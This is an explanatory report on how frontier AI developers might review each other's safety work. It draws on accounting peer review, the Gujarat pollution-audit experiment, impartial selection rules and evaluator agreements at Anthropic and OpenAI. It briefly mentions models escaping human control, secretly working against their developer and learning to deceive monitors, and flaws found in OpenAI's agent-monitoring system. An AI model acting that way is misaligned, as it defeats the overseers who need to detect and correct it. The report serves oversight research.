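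The wording varied a good deal:

- Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since replaced this version of its framework.
- OpenAI said it could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor lacked comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor.
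- Google DeepMind said it might change its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.
- Microsoft and Amazon compared a model's dangerous help with what existing tools already provided. Microsoft specifically included open-weight models.

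A weak recommendation can lower safety standards for all developers under clauses like these, even when the reviewers describe the danger accurately. Suppose reviewers find that developer A's model can help someone make a biological weapon and that A's filter is easy to get around. To avoid setting a strict precedent, they recommend only that A "consider" a better filter, and A keeps selling the model. The other developers can then cite the risk from A's model as the existing level when they decide how much protection their own models need.

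Peer review could also make these comparisons more accurate. GovAI points out that a company can easily overestimate a competitor's model or miss some of its safeguards, because it sees little from outside. A reviewer with inside access would make fewer such mistakes. But a more accurate report could also give OpenAI the rigorous confirmation that its framework requires before the company relaxes its own safeguards. The effect of better information depends on whether the review body gets the weak safeguards fixed before other members rely on them as a baseline.

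Even with perfect information, the argument from marginal risk often fails. GovAI observes that a criminal may not know which model is least protected, or may find it hard to switch to that model. An attacker may also get more use out of two models with different strengths than out of either alone. For accidents, the number of users matters. If a chatbot sometimes encourages delusions, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches more people. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the risks are independent.

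Small increases in risk also add up, which GovAI compares to a frog in slowly heating water. For example, if six developers in turn each accepted a risk 5% above the current level, the level would end up about 34% higher. Each developer could truthfully tell its reviewers that it had added very little. A review body can catch this only by comparing its members with a fixed standard or an earlier year. GovAI doubts that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to allow weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

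### Owning part of the company under review

Several large AI companies own shares in developers they might review. The best figures are for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. An amended filing with the US securities regulator showed that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the sale and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds notes convertible into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies' holdings were worth over $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

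Google was also one of seven chip and cloud suppliers that together agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public sale. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, and Microsoft was another buyer, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Microsoft already has a large interest in OpenAI. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27%, rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, and a revenue-sharing deal until 2030. AI Central is a newsletter and does not cite a filing, so the 27% figure is less certain than those for Anthropic.

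Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. That limits their control but does little to make them impartial, because a shareholder without a vote still loses money when the price falls. Asianet Newsable estimates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Google's stake by about $1.8 billion and Amazon's by about $1.9 billion. If a harsh safety report cut the $83 share price by 5%, Google would lose about $7.5 billion and Amazon about $7.9 billion.

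But Google would not necessarily be lenient. Its Anthropic stake is worth only about 4% of the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, which was $3.49 trillion in mid-November. If the same report moved enough customers from Claude to Google's Gemini to raise Alphabet's value by a little over 0.2%, the gain would cancel the loss on the Anthropic shares. An outsider cannot tell which interest would be stronger, and the answer could change from one finding to the next. A fault that affects only Claude might help Google, while one that scares businesses away from AI would hurt both Google's own AI business and its Anthropic stake.

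Business ties add to the conflict. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036, NDTV Profit reports. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon would therefore risk losing both investment gains and sales if it published a finding that slowed Anthropic's growth. Anthropic would also have a conflict if it reviewed Amazon, because it depends on Amazon to run its models and reach customers.

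These ties already affect the bodies that might organise a review. If the Frontier Model Forum's board heard a complaint about Anthropic, the directors from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft would all work for investors in Anthropic. If those three stepped aside, only the directors from Meta and OpenAI, which both compete with Anthropic, would remain. Of the Standards Authority's three founders, only Google, a major shareholder, and OpenAI, a direct rival, could review Anthropic.

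## What happened when audit firms reviewed each other

American audit firms reviewed each other for about 25 years, which is the closest precedent for a few large rivals doing so. An audit firm checks a company's published accounts so that investors can rely on them. In the mid-1970s, after several well-known bankruptcies and reports that US companies had bribed foreign officials, Congress considered regulating auditors more tightly. The profession's trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 by starting its own peer review programme, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

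About 1,200 firms eventually belonged to the programme and audited roughly 17,000 public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The largest members were the Big Five: Arthur Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

### How the reviews worked

Each member firm had a review every three years and could choose who carried it out. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm (Hilary and Lennox, 2005, *The credibility of self-regulation*). Firms picked another audit firm in 914 of the 1,001 reviews studied. The reviewer needed a good report from its own latest review. If firm A reviewed firm B, the AICPA barred B from reviewing A, and Hilary and Lennox found no breach of that rule.

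Reviewers examined the firm's quality controls rather than repeating its audits. These controls were its rules for training staff, accepting clients, staying independent of those clients and carrying out the work. Reviewers judged whether the rules were adequate and whether staff followed them. They relied on interviews and a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. Critics pointed out that a firm could prepare by tidying its files and coaching its staff.

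The reviewer then issued one of four opinions, which the AICPA published:

- **Clean:** no significant weakness. A weakness was significant if there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards.
- **Unmodified with weaknesses:** significant faults, but no serious ones.
- **Modified:** serious faults.
- **Adverse:** very serious faults. In one such case, the reviewer found five of the six audits it sampled substandard.

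An AICPA committee considered every report and could demand corrections. In December 2001 the programme expelled a firm that had received an adverse opinion, promised to fix its faults and then failed to.

#### The Public Oversight Board

The Public Oversight Board oversaw the whole system. Its five members, who came from outside the programme, and a small staff looked at every review in varying depth, concentrating on firms with many public clients or a poor record. The Board's last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen until 1981, though he had since spent 15 years running the GAO.

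The Board depended on the audit firms for money and information. In January 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had uncovered more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules. The SEC had already asked the Board to check whether other firms had the same problem. In May 2000, the AICPA section that ran the programme refused to pay for these checks. The Big Five then agreed to more limited checks, but by January 2002 the Board still did not have documents it had requested the previous July.

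A new charter in 2001 widened the Board's powers but capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. GAO reported that, according to the Board, one or more of the Big Five and the AICPA came up with the cap. An expert panel had recommended that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the AICPA rejected this.

### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001. Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy trader. Enron had paid Andersen $1 million a week in audit and consultancy fees in 2000, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). In November, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its conclusions, Enron announced that it would correct more than four years of published accounts. Lawsuits against Andersen soon followed.

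Deloitte extended the review to audits by Andersen's Houston office, which it had not previously selected. It also examined Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved in Enron's corrections, including those with special purpose entities, the separate legal vehicles that a company can use to keep debts off its own accounts. Deloitte also checked how auditors in Houston and three other offices had handled such transactions.

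But Deloitte did not look at the Enron audits. The programme's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified opinion. Its review covered 240 audits for the year to 31 August and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that the review also found poor documentation on some audits, weak communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron, and the firm did not survive the scandal.

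There is little evidence that Deloitte protected a fellow member. The Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, visited most of the offices Deloitte visited, and agreed with the opinion, though they may have been too trusting as well. A simpler explanation is that the rules excluded audits in litigation, which kept both Deloitte and the staff from reviewing the most important file, Enron's. Such an exclusion removes the audits most likely to have failed. The Board also stressed that an unmodified opinion gave no assurance about any single audit.

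Other reviews of the Big Five provide better evidence of leniency. According to CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, a report by SEC staff found that these reviews often uncovered what the staff considered major mistakes, which the final assessment then often ignored. In one review, PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations at KPMG, including five audits that the SEC thought should have been declared invalid because of conflicts of interest. A letter quoted by CFO called these the worst results from a large-firm review in 15 years. Large rivals were evidently able to find each other's faults but seem to have been less willing to let them affect the overall verdict.

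The Board's final report describes completed full reviews of three Big Five firms, all of which received unmodified opinions. It also describes Ernst & Young's review of McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm that received a modified opinion. Four reviews are far too few to show that the largest firms were lenient with each other, and McGladrey may have done worse work.

### From peer review to government-backed inspection

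In January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new regulator for auditors after discussing it with the profession but not with the Board. Three days later the Board voted to disband. After 25 years of overseeing peer review, it recommended in a parting paper that Congress end reviews by rival firms for any firm that audited more than 100 public companies. Smaller firms would still review each other, but a new independent institute would select and pay the reviewers.

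In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which took over inspecting every firm that audits public companies. The PCAOB is legally private, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Its inspections began in 2004. The AICPA kept its peer reviews but confined them largely to audits of private companies.

The table compares the two systems, mainly from the account by Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*.

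| | Peer review before 2004 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers | Usually the reviewed firm | The PCAOB |
| Who they are | Partners and managers at another firm | PCAOB staff with no current job at an audit firm |
| Who funds the overseer | Audit firms, through dues | Public companies, through compulsory fees |
| How often | Every three years | Yearly for firms with at least 100 public clients, otherwise every three years |
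| Overall rating | Published | None |
| Faults in quality controls | Published | Secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months |

The new system removed the most obvious conflicts of interest but gave up some expertise. Peer reviewers were practising auditors with current knowledge, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors averaged 12 years' experience but had left their firms. The inspections themselves changed less. Inspectors still interview staff, read files and announce their visits in advance. Lukas Löhlein argues on an LSE blog that the debate focuses too much on who controls quality and too little on how, and that box-ticking can continue even when the inspectors change.

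### Did the opinions contain real information?

If peer review was merely an exchange of favours, its opinions should have told clients nothing. Hilary and Lennox tested this with 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, leaving out Andersen's. For each reviewed firm, they counted the public companies that dismissed it, or dismissed another auditor and hired it, in the 12 months after the opinion. They measured the change as

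$$\frac{\text{clients gained} - \text{clients lost}}{1 + \text{clients at the start}}$$

The 1 in the denominator avoids dividing by zero, since about a third of the firms had no public clients. A firm that started with nine and lost one overall would score −10%.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% |

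The pattern held after Hilary and Lennox allowed for a firm's size, any lawsuits against it, and the clients it gained or lost the year before, but it was not overwhelming. Of the 41 firms that received the worst opinions, 12 lost clients on balance, two gained clients, and 27 saw no net change.

The opinions themselves probably led clients to leave bad auditors. They had no significant link with client changes in the 12 months before publication, and clients reacted only to faults they could not have seen for themselves. The opinions also matched some outside evidence of quality. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have had clients whose earlier misstatements led to SEC enforcement action, although the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

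*Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) examined audit quality using confidential data from a company that insures audit firms against liability, and so has good reason to record signs of risk. According to Lennox and Pittman's summary, firms with unfavourable peer review opinions were more likely to overwork their staff and take on risky clients. This is useful support because it does not depend on what clients believed, although overwork and risky clients are only warning signs of poor audits.

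Lennox and Pittman also summarise a study with a different result. Gunny and Zhang (2007) compared PCAOB reports and peer review reports with the quality of clients' published earnings. Clients had lower-quality earnings if the PCAOB had reported that their auditor missed breaches of accounting rules. Peer review opinions were not significantly linked to earnings quality.

#### Choosing a friendly reviewer

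Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, examined audit firms that had undergone both peer review and PCAOB inspection. Firms that chose their own reviewers, or chose reviewers with likely prior connections to them, tended to get peer review opinions that were more favourable than their later PCAOB reports. Anantharaman concludes that some firms obtained friendly reviews. The comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB looked at different audits in later years and reported faults in a different format. But these differences affected all firms, so they do not easily explain why reviewers with likely connections to a firm were more lenient.

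Lennox and Pittman found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a severe opinion. In 907 cases where a firm had two reviews in a row, firms changed reviewers in 18 of 26 cases (69%) after a modified or adverse opinion and in 283 of 881 (32%) after any other opinion. A firm may have good reasons to drop a reviewer, such as a poor working relationship, but a reviewer could still see that severe opinions put repeat business at risk. The ban on reciprocal reviews did not remove this incentive, because the reward for leniency was another contract rather than an easy review in return.

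By contrast, reviewers that competed with the firm they reviewed gave significantly worse opinions than other reviewers. Hilary and Lennox treated two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if their offices were close together, using cut-offs of 50 and 150 miles. They worry that non-competitors overlooked faults, but competitors may also have exaggerated them. Their data cannot fully settle this, but none of the reviewed firms formally disputed its report, which suggests that the faults were real.

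Another possible explanation for the lack of disputes is that reviewers, whom the firms chose, reported only faults the firms were willing to admit. When PCAOB inspectors took over, 86 firms publicly disagreed with their findings.

Firms that reviewed others also received better opinions themselves. Only firms with a good report could act as reviewers, so this would probably have happened even if reviewers had not favoured one another.

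#### Did the new inspections inform clients better?

Lennox and Pittman repeated the test of clients' reactions with 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007 and 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007. Clients again responded to the peer reviews, though much less after 2004, when reviewers stopped examining audits of public companies. Clients did not respond measurably to the PCAOB reports. Among audit firms whose PCAOB report listed several weaknesses, 34% had a net loss of clients and 32% had a net gain.

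The format of the reports was largely to blame. A PCAOB report lists the faults inspectors found in each audit they sampled. They sample more audits at larger firms, so a large firm's report is longer even if its work is better. In peer reviews, clients had paid most attention to the overall rating and to faults in quality controls. The public part of a PCAOB report contains neither, because Congress chose to keep control faults secret while firms fixed them.

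The PCAOB seems to have found the old peer review opinions useful, as it apparently started by inspecting the firms that peers had rated worst. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007.

Inspections can be useful even when their reports are uninformative. An inspector can improve a firm's work in private, and inspections may reassure investors about auditors in general. *Public audit oversight may lower costs* (Clouse, 2015) describes research suggesting that investors trust a company's figures more when a government-backed body oversees its auditor. Lennox and Pittman studied a different benefit, measuring how well clients could tell one audit firm from another.

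### One famous failure and a thousand ordinary reviews

The studies conflict with the Andersen case less than they seem to. The median firm in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff and one public client, and only seven of the 1,001 firms were national. Leaving out those seven barely changed the results, which shows that the findings came mainly from small firms. They therefore provide little evidence of how well the Big Five reviewed each other, which is the part of the programme most like peer review among AI developers.

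The studies also measured whether opinions ranked firms in roughly the right order. Reviewers could have graded every firm too generously and still produced a useful ranking, and they may well have, since only 4% of opinions were modified or adverse. A ranking helps a client choose between two auditors, but preventing a disaster requires knowing whether even the best-ranked firm is good enough.

The evidence suggests that competitors can report honestly and usefully on each other's ordinary faults, even under poor rules. It gives much less reason to trust them to judge one of the largest members, particularly during a scandal.

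### What carries over to AI developers

The most awkward similarity between the Big Five and the frontier developers is that both groups are very small. A small audit firm could choose a reviewer in another city to avoid a competitor, but the national firms could not, and neither can OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A ban on reciprocal reviews also helps less in such a small group. If each of three companies reviews one other, the ban leaves only a ring of three, like those among academic reviewers, and the fear of retaliation would remain but pass through the third company.

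GAO reported that the accounting profession had no legal power to keep its investigation files out of court. The AICPA's ethics investigators therefore generally waited two to three years for lawsuits to end before starting work on cases involving public companies. A joint AI safety body would probably face the same problem, because its reports could also end up in court. If it excluded matters in litigation, as the AICPA did, its reviewers could approve a developer's safeguards without examining the incident in which those safeguards failed. The body would need legal protection for its files, or an outside investigator with access to what the reviewers could not see.

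AI developers lack settled standards like those in accounting. A peer reviewer could check whether accounts included a required item, such as the amounts of long-term debt due over the next five years, and the firm could hardly dispute the result. Even so, the expert panel found the standards for quality controls so general that firms with weak practices could still get good opinions. There is no comparable agreement on what makes a safeguard against biological misuse adequate, so a lenient AI reviewer would have far more room to defend a favourable review as professional judgement.

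Auditing also had more than a thousand small firms, which gave clients plenty of alternatives and gave researchers enough cases to detect leniency. With half a dozen AI developers, it would take many years to gather enough reviews to identify a biased reviewer statistically. A bad report might not drive customers away either, because many people choose an AI model for its abilities and price, whereas companies hire auditors largely for their credibility with investors.

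Opinion shopping, by contrast, can happen without peer review. If a company that signed the White House accord replaces its external auditor soon after a critical report, outsiders have good reason to ask why, given the history of opinion shopping in accounting.

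## Ways to choose, separate and check reviewers who are also reviewed

Audit firms that picked their own reviewers tended to get more favorable opinions, so a body of AI developers should probably start by not letting its members choose theirs. It also has to decide how long reviewers serve, who must recuse themselves, who writes the report and who pays for it. Each rule can reduce some kind of bias, but nearly all of them require giving up some expertise, money or secrecy.

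### Choosing the reviewers

If the secretariat assigns reviewers, a developer cannot choose a lenient one, and a reviewer cannot get repeat work by being lenient. Drawing names by lot also stops members from lobbying the secretariat for a favorable reviewer. However, the reviewer may be less suitable. For example, a lottery could send a company with no biologists to assess a competitor's tests for biological weapons. The secretariat can reduce this problem by listing the members competent to do each review and drawing only from that list, as long as the reviewed developer has no say in who is on it.

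Rotation limits how long a reviewer stays with the same developer, which gives friendships and grudges less time to develop. But each new reviewer must learn how the company's tests and records work, and each change exposes the company's secrets to another competitor. Rotation is also weak protection by itself. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private firms to audit their pollution, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, nevertheless found widespread false reports. Each plant chose its next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

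A ban on direct swaps, like the AICPA's, prevents the simplest exchange of favours, but it rules out many pairings and conflicts with rotation in a small body. Suppose a body has three members and each reviews one other member a year. Under the ban, the reviews must form a ring, in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. To rotate reviewers, the body has to reverse the ring every year, so each pair of members still swaps reviews, a year apart.

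Four members have a similar problem. If A reviews B, B reviews C, C reviews D and D reviews A in the first year, then in the second year A cannot review B again and should not review D, which has just reviewed it. A therefore has to review C, and C likewise has to review A, which is a direct swap. With five members, the smallest number that works, each can review the next member in the ring one year and the member two places ahead the following year.

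Recusal removes reviewers and voters who have a stake in the result. Defining a stake is difficult because a broad definition can exclude everyone. If owning shares in Anthropic and competing with it were both grounds for recusal, none of the other founders of the planned Standards Authority could review Anthropic. A more practical rule would allow ordinary competitors but exclude large shareholders, major suppliers, and any company about to launch a rival product. To apply the last test, the secretariat would need members' launch dates, which it would have to keep from other members because they are commercially sensitive. The secretariat should also make the final decision on recusal, since a reviewer that wants to take part has a reason to play down its conflict.

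Mixed teams make it harder for one company's interests to determine the findings. To review Anthropic, for example, a body could pair an examiner from Google, a large shareholder, with one from OpenAI, a direct rival. Each examiner would have a reason to challenge the other's biases, though those biases would not necessarily cancel out. The team would still need someone from outside the industry, because the two companies might share a weakness that neither wants to criticise. The main drawback of mixed teams is that more people learn the reviewed developer's secrets.

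### Writing, paying for and checking the review

Whoever writes the report decides what goes in the summary and what goes in an appendix. If the secretariat writes it, an examiner from a competitor can contribute evidence without controlling the emphasis. The body then has to hire people who understand frontier models and could earn a great deal at the companies they review. These staff may have their own conflicts of interest, since the members control their budget and might later hire them.

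A common fund removes the reviewer's incentive to please whoever pays for the review. The members can still underfund it, as the audit profession did when it capped the Public Oversight Board's budget. Setting each member's contribution several years ahead would make this harder, but nobody can reliably predict how much testing the models of 2029 will need.

Publishing dissent reduces the pressure to agree on a mild report. An examiner who thinks the report is too lenient can explain why, and readers learn that the verdict was not unanimous. But a hostile competitor can also use a dissent to publicise an accusation that the rest of the team rejected. The body could require dissenters to cite evidence that the secretariat has checked, and print the reviewed developer's reply next to the dissent. This would make reports longer and delay them, and give the secretariat some power over what dissenters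 can say.

A second team can also repeat part of the review. This works against both leniency and hostility, because the second team compares the findings with the evidence and does not need to guess at anyone's motives. Suppose a false finding is worth $g$ to the reviewer. The second team rechecks a random share $p$ of findings and detects a false one with probability $q$, and the reviewer then pays a penalty $P$. Lying does not pay if

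$$p \cdot q \cdot P > g$$

If the team rechecks one finding in five and detects half of the false ones among those, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Losing its licence could be a large enough penalty for a small consultancy, but a voluntary body could hardly collect a $500 million fine from a company that expects to make $50 million from a competitor's delay. The body would do better to recheck every finding that could hold up a launch. Rechecking takes time, and the second team needs access too. It works best for test results, which another team can reproduce if the first one keeps its prompts and the model's answers.

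### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these rules together in a two-year field experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, a plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

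The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would check.
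- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges' staff to repeat the measurements at some of those plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

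Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The threat of punishment was serious, since about one plant in ten had its water or power cut off in the year before the study.

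The researchers tested the new system as a single package, so they could not separate the effects of assignment, payment and checks. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, checks are a weak incentive because plants still want to hire lenient auditors. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings for smoke particles were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

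The experiment is good evidence that the same people report more honestly under better rules, but peer review among AI developers differs from it in two important ways. The auditors did not compete with the textile plants, so they had little reason to exaggerate pollution. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random assignment and central payment would restrain a hostile rival. Honest experts can also disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, while engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. The findings therefore apply best to AI tests that a second team can repeat.

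### Impartial rules and their limits

Mathematicians and economists have looked for procedures that give a reviewer nothing to gain by lying. Under an impartial rule, no member's report can change that member's own result. If $f_i$ is member $i$'s result, $x_i$ is its report and $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports, then an impartial rule satisfies

$$f_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = f_i(x_i', x_{-i})$$

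for any other report $x_i'$ that the member could have made.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) looked for such rules for a group that must choose a fixed number of its own members using only their endorsements of each other. Their method randomly splits the group into subgroups and ignores endorsements within each subgroup. It then picks the members of each subgroup with the most endorsements from the other subgroups.

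Suppose six developers want to choose the two members with the best safety frameworks as models for the rest. The draw puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other.

| Member | Endorsed by | All endorsements | Endorsements from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, E | 2 | 2 |
| B | A, C, F | 3 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 0 |
| D | B | 1 | 1 |
| E | A, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| F | E | 1 | 0 |

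In a simple count, B and E would win with three endorsements each. But A could withdraw its endorsements of both, which would leave A, B and E tied on two and give A a chance of a place. Under the partition method, this would not help A, because A competes only with B and C, and its opinion of B does not count. Its opinion of E counts only in the contest between D, E and F.

The method chooses A and E. The drawback is that B, which more members endorsed, loses its place to A because two of B's three endorsements came from its own group.

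Alon and colleagues proved that if the split into two groups is random, the chosen members together have, on average, at least a quarter as many endorsements as the best possible choice. Using more groups brings the result close to the best as the number of places to fill grows. The one-quarter guarantee is weak for a small body, since choosing two of six members at random already gives a third of the best total on average.

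Impartial selection needs randomness, because a non-random rule can pass over the only member with an endorsement. Suppose a body of two must choose one member, A and B endorse each other, and a non-random rule chooses A. If B withdraws its endorsement, impartiality means B's own result cannot change, so A still wins even though only B now has an endorsement. Alon and colleagues proved that the same failure can happen in a body of any size that must choose a fixed number of members, unless it chooses everyone.

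Even a random rule is vulnerable to collusion. If two members can coordinate their reports, no rule that removes their incentive to lie can guarantee much more than a lottery. If two of six members are to be chosen, such a rule can guarantee at most two-fifths of the best total, compared with one-third for a lottery.

#### Why three members are too few

With three members, the partition method usually produces a group of two and a group of one. If the body is choosing two members, the member in the group of one automatically gets a place and decides which of the other two gets the second, so the pair's opinions have no effect.

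A cleverer rule would not solve the problem. Suppose each of three members nominates another for a prize, and the rule must give the prize to anyone whom both others nominate. Let A nominate B, B nominate C and C nominate A. If the rule picks A, then A would have lost by nominating C instead, because C would have had two nominations. A's own nomination therefore affects whether A wins, which an impartial rule must not allow. The same argument rules out B and C. Drawing lots does not help, because an impartial rule would have to give each member a zero chance of winning. The rule can be impartial only if it sometimes awards no prize.

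Larger groups face a similar limit. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied rules without randomness in which each person nominates one other. They proved that no impartial rule of this kind can guarantee both that someone nominated by everyone else wins and that someone nominated by nobody loses.

#### What impartiality leaves unsolved

A body that grades each member against a fixed standard largely avoids these paradoxes, because it does not have to choose winners. If OpenAI grades Anthropic's safety framework, its report need not affect OpenAI's own grade. The procedure is then impartial in the mathematical sense, but OpenAI can still benefit if a bad grade delays Anthropic's next model. OpenAI's total gain might be

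$$u = v + c \cdot t$$

where $v$ is the value of its own grade, $t$ is the length of Anthropic's delay in weeks and $c$ is what each week is worth to OpenAI. An impartial rule prevents OpenAI's report from changing $v$ but does nothing about $c \cdot t$.

Alon and colleagues assume that members care only about whether they themselves are selected. They also discuss members who benefit when someone they endorse succeeds, but competitors often benefit when someone else fails. Their model covers only one round of reports, so members may still fear that someone they criticise will retaliate in a later review.

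Impartial rules are therefore most useful when a body must choose among its members, for example to fill seats on a review committee. To limit what members can gain by delaying a rival's launch, the body could let only outside evaluators make findings that can hold up a launch.

### Replacing rivals with outside evaluators

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements under which outside evaluators would work inside the two companies. The terms vary considerably between evaluators. The table compares three agreements, based on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo Research's terms.

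| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
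| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

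According to NDTV, Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has reached the third. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

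OpenAI's agreements are more limited than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

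METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Competitors are least suited to that check, and using evaluators in their place has not yet provided it at OpenAI.

#### Disputes over redaction

Redaction causes disputes because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, details of how a company trained a model might help a competitor copy the model and also explain why it learned to deceive its monitors.

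Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as recently as 5 October, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express that quoted people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

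An earlier exercise had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether an omission was important.

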